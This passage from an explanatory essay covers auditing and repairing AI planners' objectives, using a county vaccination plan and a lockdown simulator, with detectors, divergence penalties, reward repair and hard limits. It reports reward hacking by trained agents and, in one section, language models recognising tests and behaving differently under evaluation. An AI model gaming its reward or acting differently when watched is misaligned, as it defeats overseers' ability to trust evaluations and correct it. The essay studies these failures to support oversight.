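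- the extra minutes people travel to get vaccinated
- 9 × the number of people each district still has to vaccinate to reach its target, counted every month and multiplied by the district's share of the county's commuters
- 150 × the average district's population × the gap between the districts with the highest and lowest share of residents vaccinated, counted in each of the first two months

The second term also shrinks by a tenth each month. The county has 26 health districts, so an average one has 1/26 of the commuters. If one of its residents waits an extra month at the start of the campaign, the total rises by 9 × 0.9 / 26 ≈ 0.31 minutes. In the formula, a month without protection therefore equals about 19 seconds of travel. The third term has a larger effect. If one district vaccinates everybody in a month and another vaccinates nobody, the gap counts the same as 150/26 ≈ 5.8 minutes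 of extra travel for every resident of the county.

Few people have an opinion about a weight of 9, but most could say whether 19 seconds is too low. Even if they reject the trade-off, the advice may still be good. Vaccinating one district before another need not make anyone drive further, so even a tiny weight can decide who goes first. But officials can tell from the low figure that the software will sacrifice speed for small gains in convenience wherever the two conflict.

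An audit like this can't show whether a term measures what its name suggests, what a thorough search will do with the formula, or whether a system has learned a different goal in training. A language model usually has no formula for outcomes that an auditor could read. *IR³* (2026) describes a partial substitute, which compares a language model's behaviour before and after training, reconstructs a reward that would explain the change, and inspects that reward for signs of hacking. The researchers tested the method by comparing its reconstructions with five rewards they already knew.

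### Testing the proxy against the outcome

Zhang and colleagues' second term is a proxy for health. They wanted to prevent infections, but a full epidemic model would have made the problem too hard to solve, so the software counts unvaccinated people instead. They then used a separate, more detailed simulation, fitted to the county's cases, hospitalisations and deaths in 2020, to estimate how many infections each plan would have averted by the end of that year.

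The proxy was tested by raising the weight on the health term, running the search again, and checking whether the new plan averted more infections. The number of infections averted rose up to a weight of 9, then levelled off and fell slightly. At very high weights, the software sent vaccines only to the busiest districts, and the virus could still spread in the others.

The weight on equality produced a similar pattern. The inequality score in the table is the sum of the coverage gaps in the first two months, so the worst possible score is 2.

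| What the software minimised | Infections averted | Inequality score |
|---|---|---|
| Travel only | 390,252 | 1.60 |
| Travel and the health term | 403,588 | 1.96 |
| Travel, health and a moderate weight on equality (150) | 408,084 | 0.83 |
| Travel, health and a very high weight on equality (1,000) | 403,718 | 0 |

The health term prevented about 13,000 more infections than minimising travel alone. A moderate weight on equality prevented another 4,500, although its purpose was fairness. The health term gave too little weight to the quieter districts, and the equality term happened to correct this. The additional 4,500 is only about 1% of the infections averted, so I wouldn't put much weight on its exact size.

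This is a good test because the team reran the search at every weight, so the test covered the high-scoring plans on which proxies tend to fail. Comparing the health term with infections across a few plans drawn up by officials could easily have missed the decline above 9.

The test is limited, though, because its "outcome" comes from another simulation by the same team, in which vaccination begins in mid-2020, before any vaccine was available. It also uses infections as a proxy for harm, so an infection in a 25-year-old counts as much as one in an 80-year-old. The software has data only on where people live and work. Two plans could avert the same number of infections but lead to very different numbers of deaths. The detailed simulation tracks deaths, so the team could run the same test on them.

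A proxy may also work on average but fail for one group, as health spending did for Black patients in Obermeyer and colleagues' study. A proxy test should therefore report the outcome separately for each group on the audit's list.

### Changing the weights and assumptions

Zhang and colleagues ran several sensitivity tests, which change an input and check whether the advice changes. When the software minimised travel and measured it only from people's homes, ignoring commutes, two of the six sites moved. In the full model, no sites moved when the team assumed that immunity took a month to develop, that the vaccine gave only 80% protection, or that officials revised the plan weekly instead of monthly. No sites moved when the team changed the weight on equality from zero to 1,000, either.

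The list of sites is only part of the advice, however. The plan from the version that ignored commuting vaccinated everyone in the Central district in the first month and nobody in Pomona for two months. The plan from the full version had the same six sites but distributed the vaccine much more evenly. Comparing only the two maps would have shown no change. The people running a sensitivity test need to decide beforehand which changes matter, and for residents of Pomona the appointment date matters more than the site's address.

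The estimated size of a benefit can be more sensitive to assumptions than the recommendation itself. Zhang and colleagues also fixed the sites at the six the county used in 2021 and let the software assign people to them. Travel time was about 40% higher than under the recommended plan, but the recommended plan averted only 229 more infections, out of about 408,000. When they assumed that inconvenient trips deter some people from getting vaccinated, the difference grew to 3,813. The health case for moving the sites therefore depends mostly on a factual assumption about behaviour. The choice also depends on values, since the county's sites had a slightly better inequality score (0.72 against 0.83). An official who cared much more about equality than about driving time might have kept them.

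Some planners are less stable. Saeidpour and Rohani's planner for Britain, for example, switched abruptly between suppressing the virus and doing nothing when one weight passed a threshold. A council can use a result like that to decide which weight to debate first.

Sensitivity tests vary only the terms already in a planner's objective, so they do not reveal missing ones. A planner with no term for schooling will give the same advice however much parents value school, so its advice will appear stable in the test.

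### Scoring a trained system on what it was not trained for

Once the software exists, testers can run it through simulated epidemics and measure outcomes that were left out of its reward. They don't need to agree on how to weight these outcomes, because they can count the days the school was closed, the deaths, and the people who lost their income.

Testers should repeat this at several levels of optimisation pressure, because the lockdown planners' behaviour changed suddenly at a certain network size, and results from small planners gave little warning of the change. Longer training and finer control of actions can also add pressure. In a video game where an agent flies a plane up a river, Pan and colleagues found that longer training first improved both the proxy and true scores, then improved the proxy score while lowering the true one. In their traffic simulator, giving the self-driving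 cars finer control of their acceleration left the proxy score about the same and lowered the true one. A council could ask its contractor for versions with different network sizes and training times, including at least one more powerful than the version it plans to use.

Watching what the system does also helps detect a mismatch. In another version of the river game, agents scored points for staying alive while shooting as little as possible. Some found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the game ran on, which earned a high score. Anyone watching could see that something was wrong without using a second formula.

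*Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) automates part of this work. One of its detectors raises an alarm during training when the correlation between the proxy and the true objective falls more than 0.5 below its expected level. This detector can work only where somebody can measure the true objective, and, like any check on correlation, it could miss a constant loss.

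None of these tests can show what happens when residents tire of the rules, because the simulated residents in PandemicSimulator never tire of them.

### Comparing a system with a trusted rule

Often nobody can write down even a rough version of the true objective. Pan and colleagues therefore proposed checks that need only a *trusted rule*, a decision rule that people have examined and found acceptable, though not necessarily the best. They used a planner with a small network as the trusted rule for the lockdown simulator.

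The detector runs the unknown planner through 32 simulated epidemics. On each day it records the planner's probabilities of raising, keeping or lowering the stage, and the trusted rule's probabilities in the same situation. It then measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. One measure is the Hellinger distance, which Pan and colleagues define as half the sum of (√p − √q)² over the possible actions, where p and q are the planner's and the trusted rule's probabilities for an action.

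Suppose that when four people are ill, the unknown planner has a 90% chance of raising the stage and a 10% chance of keeping it, while the trusted rule has a 10% chance of raising it and a 90% chance of keeping it. Each action contributes (√0.9 − √0.1)² = 0.4, and the distance is half the sum of the two contributions, or 0.4. Identical rules have a distance of 0, and rules with no action in common have a distance of 1.

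The detector then has to combine the daily distances into one score. Two of Pan and colleagues' detectors take the average, and the third takes the range, meaning the largest distance minus the smallest. These scores can rank planners differently. For example, a planner that matches the trusted rule on 195 days out of 200 and differs by 0.4 on the other five has an average of 0.01 and a range of 0.4. A planner that differs by only 0.03 every day has an average of 0.03 and a range of zero. The average makes the second planner look more suspicious, although only the first ever differs much from the trusted rule.

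The researchers tried the detectors on 13 lockdown planners, six of which they had labelled problematic and seven acceptable. That makes 42 pairs of one problematic and one acceptable planner. A useful detector should give the problematic planner the higher score in most pairs, and guessing would get about half right.

| Detector | Pairs in the right order | Acceptable planners wrongly flagged when the detector catches all six problematic ones |
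|---|---|---|
| Average Jensen–Shannon divergence (another measure of distance) | 19 of 42 (45.2%) | 5 of 7 |
| Average Hellinger distance | 25 of 42 (59.5%) | 4 of 7 |
| Range of Hellinger distance | 37 of 42 (88.1%) | 1 of 7 |

Pan and colleagues give the percentages and a second accuracy score, and the other figures are calculated from these. The first detector did slightly worse than guessing. The third did well, perhaps because a planner that locks down too early differs sharply from the trusted rule on a few days and resembles it on the rest.

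But the test used only 13 planners. Each problematic planner appears in seven of the 42 pairs, so ranking one planner differently could move the result by up to 17 percentage points. One author did all the labelling, by comparing the planners' scores on the fuller objective, and the team left out any planner whose label was ambiguous, though real cases would include such planners. The best detector for lockdowns also scored only 57.1% on one of the traffic tasks, where the other two reached 74.6%, so a council with an unlabelled planner would have no way of knowing which detector to rely on.

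A deeper problem is that unusual behaviour can be good. All five of the third detector's mistakes came from ranking one acceptable planner as more suspicious than five of the six problematic ones. The labels "acceptable" and "problematic" are also debatable, since they depend on the fuller score's steep penalty for acting early.

Evidence from simpler settings suggests the same. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) compared three kinds of agent in four small grid worlds: a safe one, one trained on a flawed reward, and one trained on the true reward. It tested whether any penalty for departing from the safe agent's behaviour would rank the agent trained on the true reward above the other two. In many cases none did, because any penalty strong enough to rule out the hacking also ruled out the real improvement.

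Newer detectors are mostly for language models, and several still measure how far a model has moved from a starting point. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) measures the share of a model's answers that are statistical outliers compared with its answers before reinforcement learning, and finds that this share rises when reward hacking begins. But according to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, a model can exploit a shortcut such as flattery while its overall behaviour hardly changes, so a measure of total distance may miss this. A lockdown planner could do something similar by behaving normally for months, then lifting every restriction just before its scoring period ends.

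An AI system can also read the training records. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested this on six training runs, using a specialised detector and Claude Code, a general-purpose programming agent. Claude Code often recognised that hacking was present but was less reliable than the specialised detector at identifying when it had started. Knowing when it started would help an engineer who wanted to go back to an earlier version of a planner. No published work seems to have tested these later detectors on epidemic planning, so the 13 planners remain the most direct evidence.

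### When a language model suspects a test

The lockdown planner receives case counts and hospital numbers and cannot tell a test from real use, but a language model may notice that a request looks artificial. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

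A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would in real use because of the test, or worse because it has worked out that nothing in a simulation has real consequences (*EvalDetectBench*, 2026). Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in similar real use at OpenAI. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for, correctly or incorrectly, changed its results substantially.

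A small experiment in the forum post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) seems to conflict with this, but the two results may be compatible. Adding one sentence to a task designed to tempt models into cheating cut the cheating rate of Anthropic's Fable 5.2 from 34% to 7%. However, that sentence described the task as part of a benchmark that measures agents' behaviour, so it also hinted at the purpose of the test. peralice calls the findings very tentative.

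Recognising a test doesn't always change a model's behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which models' remarks about being tested had little effect on their behaviour. It also cites an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the test.

A scenario set in an obviously invented city is probably a poor way for a health ministry to test an AI adviser. It would be better to give the model the same briefing papers that officials receive during an ordinary flu season, keep its advice from the people making decisions, and later compare that advice with what they did. This would still test the model only in ordinary seasons, although its advice matters most in emergencies.

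### A checklist for the lockdown planner

Suppose a contractor offers the council the planner from the lockdown experiments that was trained on a proxy reward that omits political cost. That reward falls by 0.01 a day for each critically ill person and by 0.1 for the strictest stage. The council could check the planner as follows.

1. **List the losses that have no term.** The formula leaves out mild illness, deaths, schooling, family visits, how the burden is shared, and whether residents accept the restrictions. The last of these is the omission that did the damage in the experiments, and the council could find it with a pencil.

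2. **Put the trade-offs to residents.** Stage 2 closes the school. Four weeks at stage 2 instead of stage 1 lower the reward by 0.64, as much as 64 days of critical illness. If a typical patient is critically ill for ten days, that is about six patients. The council can ask parents, teachers and people with lung disease whether they would accept a month without school to spare six people that illness. If most of them refuse in either direction, the weight is wrong for this town.

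3. **Test each term against what it stands for.** Ten days at stage 4 and 28 days at stage 2 carry almost the same penalty for strictness (1.00 and 0.99), but the second plan closes the school for nearly three times as long. Strictness is therefore a poor proxy for lost schooling. The council should also check, over many simulated epidemics, whether plans with less critical illness have fewer deaths.

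4. **Vary the numbers people dispute.** The council should find out whether its verdict on the planner depends on the fuller score's large weight on political cost. Going by the median scores, which put about 27 points of political cost against a gain of at most 2.65 on everything else, the planner would still come out worse than the one trained on the fuller score if political cost counted a tenth as much. At a hundredth, where raising the stage with nobody ill would cost the same as one day at the strictest stage, it might come out better. The council doesn't need an exact weight, only an idea of which of these is closer to what residents think.

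5. **Run it at several sizes and in unfamiliar epidemics.** These should include a disease that kills people at home and a public that gradually stops complying. The testers count deaths, days without school, and the times the planner raises the stage while fewer than five people are ill. A simple tally of these early steps would probably have exposed the planner's behaviour in the experiments without any formula for political cost.

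6. **Compare it with a rule the town already trusts, and read the days on which they differ most.** For this planner, those would probably be the early steps up. The council can show residents and health officials what the planner saw on those days, what it did, and how the simulated epidemic went afterwards under each rule. If people would have accepted the early lockdown, the planner has found an improvement on the trusted rule. If they would not, their reasons tell the council what the formula is missing.

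## Correcting a flawed objective

If the council finds that its planner's objective has no term for political damage, it can add one, but it must then choose a formula and a weight that can be as hard to defend as the steep penalty in the lockdown experiments. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to make a planner safer when nobody can write down the full objective.

### Staying close to a base rule

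A proxy is most likely to fail in situations that ordinary behaviour rarely produces. Laidlaw and colleagues let the planner pursue the proxy but penalise it for spending its time in different situations from the base rule. They prove a lower bound on how much the planner improves on that rule:

T ≥ (P − √((1 − r²) × D)) / r

T is the planner's gain over the base rule on the true objective, and P is its gain on the proxy, each in standard deviations of the base rule's daily scores. r is the correlation between the two objectives under the base rule, and D is the chi-squared divergence, which measures how much the planner's days differ from the base rule's. The true gain is at least the proxy gain minus an allowance for departing from the base rule, all divided by the correlation.

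To calculate D, we sort the days into kinds by situation and action. For each kind, we square the planner's share of days and divide by the base rule's share, then we add up the results and subtract 1. If the planner spends 40% of its days on a kind that makes up 10% of the base rule's, D is 0.4²/0.1 + 0.6²/0.9 − 1 = 1. Kinds that are rare under the base rule can raise D much more, and an increase from 0.1% of days to 10% gives a D of about 9.8. If the planner does something the base rule never does, D is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing.

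With a correlation of 0.8 and a divergence of 1, the allowance is √(0.36 × 1) = 0.6. A proxy gain of 1 standard deviation then guarantees a true gain of (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5. A proxy gain of 0.6 guarantees no true gain, because subtracting the allowance leaves zero.

Liu and colleagues later proved a tighter bound, which gives a larger guarantee in the same case.

| Proxy gain | True gain guaranteed by the original bound | True gain guaranteed by the tighter bound |
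|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

Both bounds reach zero at the same proxy gain, whatever the correlation and divergence. The tighter bound can guarantee a larger improvement, but only where the original also guarantees one.

In practice, the planner maximises its proxy score minus λ × √D, where λ is √(1 − r²) times the standard deviation of the base rule's proxy scores. A weaker correlation therefore increases the penalty. Copying the base rule gives zero gain and zero divergence, so the planner always has at least one safe option, though the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will find a better one.

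### Why situations matter more than single actions

Developers of language models already use a similar penalty for large differences between the probabilities that the trained and original models give to each possible output. For a chatbot that gives a single answer, this is equivalent to comparing situations, but a planner acts every day, and small differences in its actions can add up to a very different epidemic.

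Laidlaw and colleagues show this with the diabetes simulator. A system trained to save money gave only slightly less insulin at each step than the base rule, so comparing single doses revealed little difference. But the small reductions accumulated, and the patient's glucose typically ended up far outside the healthy range.

The same thing could happen in the council's town. Suppose that on a day when almost nobody is ill, the base rule has a 1% chance of tightening restrictions and the planner has a 5% chance. On any one day they nearly always do the same thing. Over 30 such days, however, the base rule has a 26% chance of tightening early at least once, and the planner has a 79% chance. Each early tightening leads to weeks that the base rule would seldom have produced. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty based on actions alone can guarantee a true improvement.

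### Results in the lockdown simulator

Laidlaw and colleagues tried six versions of the penalty on the planner whose proxy leaves out political cost. They compared actions, situations, or both together, and measured the difference with either the chi-squared divergence or the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Developers commonly use KL divergence for language models, and it penalises rare behaviour less severely than chi-squared does. The table gives the median fuller score over five runs. The base rule scored −12.26.

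| What the penalty compares | KL | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|
| Actions only | −12.20 | −12.29 |
| Situations only | −10.24 | −10.68 |
| Situations and actions | −11.73 | −11.17 |

All six versions prevented the collapse to −29.57 that followed training on the proxy alone. Penalties on actions left the planner's score about where it started. The planner trained on the fuller score reached −2.65, and the best of the six versions closed about a fifth of the gap between the base rule and that planner.

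The best result doesn't match the theory very well, because the bound uses the chi-squared divergence but the highest median came from KL. The KL runs also varied more, with a standard deviation of 0.54 against 0.15 for chi-squared. The clearest pattern in the table is that comparing situations gave better results with both measures.

A bigger problem with using these figures as a forecast is that Laidlaw and colleagues tried several strengths for each penalty and reported the one with the best fuller score. A council could choose the strength this way only if it already had the fuller score, in which case it could simply train on that score.

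### Preparing for the worst matching objective

Liu and colleagues avoid choosing the penalty this way. They consider every objective that has a given correlation with the proxy under the base rule, and train the planner to do as well as it can on the one where it scores worst. In a second version, they limit these objectives to weighted sums of known terms, such as infections, the stage and changes of stage. They chose the assumed correlation using the planner's worst-case score, without using the fuller score.

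| Decision rule | Proxy score | Fuller score | Political cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rule | −12.01 | −12.01 | 0 |
| Laidlaw and colleagues' method, as rerun | −10.61 | −12.84 | 2.23 |
| Worst-case training, any objective | −11.01 | −11.01 | 0 |
| Worst-case training, weighted sums only | −5.93 | −9.90 | 3.97 |

The last column is the difference between the two scores. In this rerun, Laidlaw and colleagues' method did slightly worse than the base rule, so by their own definition it was still reward hacking. The method improved to −11.06 when Liu and colleagues gave more training to the network that estimates how far the planner has strayed.

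The planner with the best fuller score also had the highest political cost. It gained about 6 points on illness and restrictions and lost about 4 by tightening restrictions early. That is a net gain on the fuller score, but a resident who objected to early lockdowns on principle would prefer the planner that never imposed one. Staying close to a base rule limits the total damage but doesn't protect any particular thing the proxy leaves out.

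The method is also sensitive to the assumed correlation. With values from 0.7 to 0.9, worst-case training over all objectives scored about −11. With values from 0.1 to 0.6, it scored between −13 and −19, worse than the base rule. A large penalty based on a poor estimate of the divergence seems a more likely cause than excessive caution, which Liu and colleagues give as the reason for similar results in other simulators. A planner that was merely too cautious would have stayed near −12.

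They suggest estimating the correlation by having someone score a sample of the base rule's days on the true objective. If 100 independent days gave a correlation of 0.8, a standard calculation would put the real figure between about 0.72 and 0.86. (Consecutive days of an epidemic resemble one another, so a real sample would be less informative.)

For this planner, though, the estimate would mislead the council. The base rule had the same average on both scores, so it almost never incurred political cost, and the two scores would be almost perfectly correlated in a sample of its days. The formula for λ would then give almost no penalty. The harm comes from early lockdowns, which the base rule hardly ever imposed, so scoring more of its ordinary days would not reveal it.

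### Repairing the reward from comparisons

Staying close to a poor base rule also limits how good the planner can become. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues instead change the reward itself, in a method called Preference-Based Reward Repair that they published in October 2025 and have since revised. It adds a correction to the proxy and learns that correction from people's judgements about which of two outcomes is better. For the lockdown simulator, the loop works like this:

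1. Train a planner on the current reward, which at first is just the proxy.
2. Run the planner through 79 simulated epidemics, and the base rule through another 79.
3. Pair every epidemic under the planner with every epidemic under the base rule, and ask which of the two is better. That makes 79 × 79 = 6,241 comparisons.
4. Train a neural network to produce a correction that, added to the proxy, makes the total scores agree with the answers.
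5. Return to the first step with the corrected reward.

Many corrections could explain the same answers. If people prefer the epidemic under the base rule but the proxy scores the one under the planner higher, the network could raise the first epidemic's score or lower the second's. The method favours lowering, because reward hacking usually involves behaviour that the proxy overrates. Raising the base rule's score would also teach the planner to copy the base rule, including its mistakes. Where the proxy already agrees with people, the method discourages changes to its scores. Both biases weaken as more of the comparisons agree with the proxy, so the network can still learn other kinds of correction.

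In the lockdown simulator, the repaired planner outperformed the base rule. After two rounds, it also substantially outperformed planners trained by every alternative method, including learning a reward from scratch and using Laidlaw and colleagues' best penalty. Its advantage over each alternative was statistically significant in at least one round, though each method had only three runs. Further training on the repaired reward gave the same or better results, which is encouraging because extra optimisation often exposes a flawed reward. In the diabetes simulator, further training eventually made the repaired system worse.

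The main limitation is that a program, not people, compared the epidemics. It prefers epidemic A to epidemic B with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is A's fuller score minus B's. When the scores differ by one point, the program chooses the better epidemic 73% of the time. When they differ by 17 points, roughly the gap between the base rule and the planner trained on the proxy, it almost always does. The experiment therefore shows that comparisons can recover an objective that somebody has already written down.

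Real residents might give different answers. The preferences of those who favor a short early lockdown would match the proxy, so the method would change little, which might be right but would differ from the experiment's result. Public preference surveys show that residents would also disagree with one another, so a single correction cannot satisfy them all.

At a minute per comparison, one round would also take one person about 104 hours. If people's answers were consistent, ranking all 158 epidemics from best to worst would settle the same pairs with only about 1,000 comparisons. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used simulated answers partly because collecting so many from experts would have cost too much.

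People's judgements also depend on what they are shown. If each epidemic comes with a chart of hospital patients and closure levels, a parent has to work out how long the school was shut before marking the epidemic down for lost schooling. The correction is also limited to what the simulator records. If the simulator doesn't measure what children learn, the network can penalise school closures in general, but it can't distinguish a school with good remote lessons from one with none.

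Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that if the judge's answers are error-free and several other conditions hold, the planner does at least as well as the base rule once it stops changing between rounds. It may still fall short of the best available rule. When the planner beats the base rule in every comparison and the proxy ranks them the same way, the answers give no reason for further correction, even if a much better plan exists that neither the planner nor the base rule has tried.

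### Discounting uncertain rewards

Another approach needs neither a base rule nor comparisons. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, reduces the value of an action when estimates of that value disagree. The system trains several estimators of long-run reward, which start from different random settings, and also collects reward ratings from several annotators. It then scores each action as

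value / (1 + λ × (α × disagreement among estimators + β × disagreement among annotators))

where λ, α and β set the strength of the discount. With all three at 1, an action worth 12 with disagreements of 0.3 and 0.2 scores 12/1.5 = 8. It loses to an action worth 10 on which everybody agrees.

Singha tested the method on small grid worlds and simulated walking robots, using three synthetic annotators in place of people. In the grid worlds, some squares were traps that gave points without bringing the agent closer to its goal. On the largest grid, the method cut visits to the traps by 93.6%, from about 4,290 to 274 over the last 100 episodes. The average reward also fell, from about 166 to 1.2. Singha describes the low reward as intentional, since the traps had supplied most of the points. But reaching the goal was worth 10, so an average of 1.2 suggests that the agent seldom got there, and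 traps are much easier to avoid when the agent doesn't also have to reach a goal.

The method would need changes to work on the lockdown planner, whose rewards are all zero or negative. Dividing a negative number by 1.5 brings it closer to zero, so the discount would make uncertain actions look better. An uncertain action worth −10 would score −6.7 and beat an action whose value is known to be −8. Engineers could add a constant to make every value positive, but the size of the constant would then affect which action is chosen. An uncertain action worth −2 beats a known −9 if the constant is 20 (12 against 11) but loses if it is 100 (65 against 91).

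A more basic problem is the assumption that errors in the reward show up as disagreement between estimators. This may be true in unfamiliar situations, where the estimators have little data, but it is less likely when the reward formula is missing a term. If the formula omits political cost, estimators that all learn from it can agree closely about an early lockdown and all overrate it. Likewise, the American care programme's software predicted spending well, so doubt about its predictions would not have exposed its bias.

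People can also disagree because their interests differ. If the pensioner with lung disease rates a school closure highly and the parent of three rates it poorly, each may be reporting their own interests correctly. The formula would make the planner reluctant to close the school, which favours the parent. Singha's results therefore provide little evidence about epidemics, though the method might help a planner recognise a disease unlike any it had trained on.

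### Hard limits

A council can also forbid an outcome instead of choosing how much weight to give it in the score. In the experiments, it could bar the planner from raising the stage while fewer than five of the town's 1,000 people are infected, critically ill or dead. Under the fuller score's formula, this rule would remove political cost entirely.

The council would still have to choose the threshold and a way to tell whether infections have reached it. The planner has no access to the true number of infections. At the testing rates in the original simulator, five infections would produce about one positive test a day, so a limit based on test results would sometimes block a step that the council meant to allow. The limit would also apply to a far deadlier disease, for which residents might want restrictions at the first case.

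Limits work poorly for harms that grow gradually. If the council capped school closures at 20 days, the planner would have no more reason than before to avoid the first 20. Every stage from stage 2 up closes the school, so the cap would also limit strong restrictions to 20 days unless engineers separated school closures from the stages. In a severe epidemic, the planner might then be unable to keep the hospital within capacity, and the council would have to decide which limit to relax.

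Laidlaw and colleagues object that constraints only move the difficulty from writing a reward to writing the constraints. Singha similarly argues that a system can obey every constraint and still exploit its reward. Both are right that constraints don't repair the objective. But writing constraints can be easier than writing a reward, because people may agree on what to forbid without agreeing on how much it should count in the reward.

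### Human approval and scheduled revision

Requiring an official to approve each recommendation assumes that the official can recognise a bad plan. In the care programme, doctors' involvement barely changed which patients got in, which isn't encouraging. Daily approval would also have the same weakness as a penalty on single actions. An official who sees only "go up one stage today" has little to object to, even if it is the third such step in a week and almost nobody is ill.

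It would be better for the official to approve a course of action. The proposal should show the stages the planner expects to use over the next two months, the projected number of patients, the days without school, and the same figures for the base rule. The official can then judge the situations the planner would lead to. When an official refuses a plan, the council should record the alternative they preferred, so that it has a real comparison to use in repairing the reward.

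Scheduled revision means setting dates in advance for changing the objective, on the assumption that the first version will be wrong in some respects. Designers already revise objectives informally. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe the usual process as writing a reward, training a system, watching what it does and editing the reward to remove unwanted incentives. They suspect that this is slow and depends on expertise that people in fields such as public health often lack. With fixed dates, at least, nobody has to prove a disaster before the council reviews the formula.

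How often an objective should be reviewed depends on how quickly the harm appears. Dutch priorities shifted within about six weeks of lockdown, so an annual review would have come too late to help. Monthly reviews could catch a change like that, but not the slower effects of missed schooling. Reviews also tend to reflect the complaints people make, and the patients whom the care programme overlooked never knew they had anything to complain about.

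Training a planner on a revised objective can expose a new gap between that objective and human values. Once the planner loses points for early lockdowns, it may replace them with longer school closures later. The council should therefore repeat its checks after every change, and the planner's authority should lapse on the review date unless the council votes to renew it. Otherwise a busy council could put off the review while the planner keeps using the old formula.

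### What somebody has to know

Every remedy depends on some knowledge of what people want, but the amount and kind differ.

| Remedy | What somebody has to know |
|---|---|
| Adding the missing term | What is missing, how to measure it and how much it matters |
| Staying close to a base rule | That the base rule is acceptable, and how far to trust the proxy away from it |
| Repairing the reward from comparisons | Which of two whole epidemics is better, many times over |
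| Discounting uncertain rewards | Enough to rate actions, with errors that show up as disagreement |
| Hard limits | Which outcomes to rule out, and how to detect them |
| Human approval | Whether a proposed plan is acceptable, before anyone carries it out |
| Scheduled revision | Whether past results were acceptable, in time to change course |

Fixes for language models have similar requirements. Those compared in *Countdown-Code* (2026), which describes a test environment for reward hacking, all need some access to the true reward or to whether the model has hacked. One fix subtracts a fixed penalty whenever a detector catches the model hacking during training. Larger penalties cut one model's hacking rate from 38% to 15% on one set of programming problems and from 14% to 3% on another. Another fix removes examples of hacking from the data before training begins. Tests can often supply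 the true reward or reveal hacking when the task is to write a program, but there is no equivalent test for a lockdown.

The council can choose a method based on what it already knows. If nearly everyone agrees that the planner must never ban visits to the dying, a hard limit is the simplest choice and needs no new training method. If residents can't say how heavily the objective should penalise an early lockdown but can judge two epidemics side by side, using their comparisons is more promising, and a trial with a few dozen real residents would test what the simulated answers could not. If the council trusts only its old rule, it should keep the planner close to that rule and expect modest gains.
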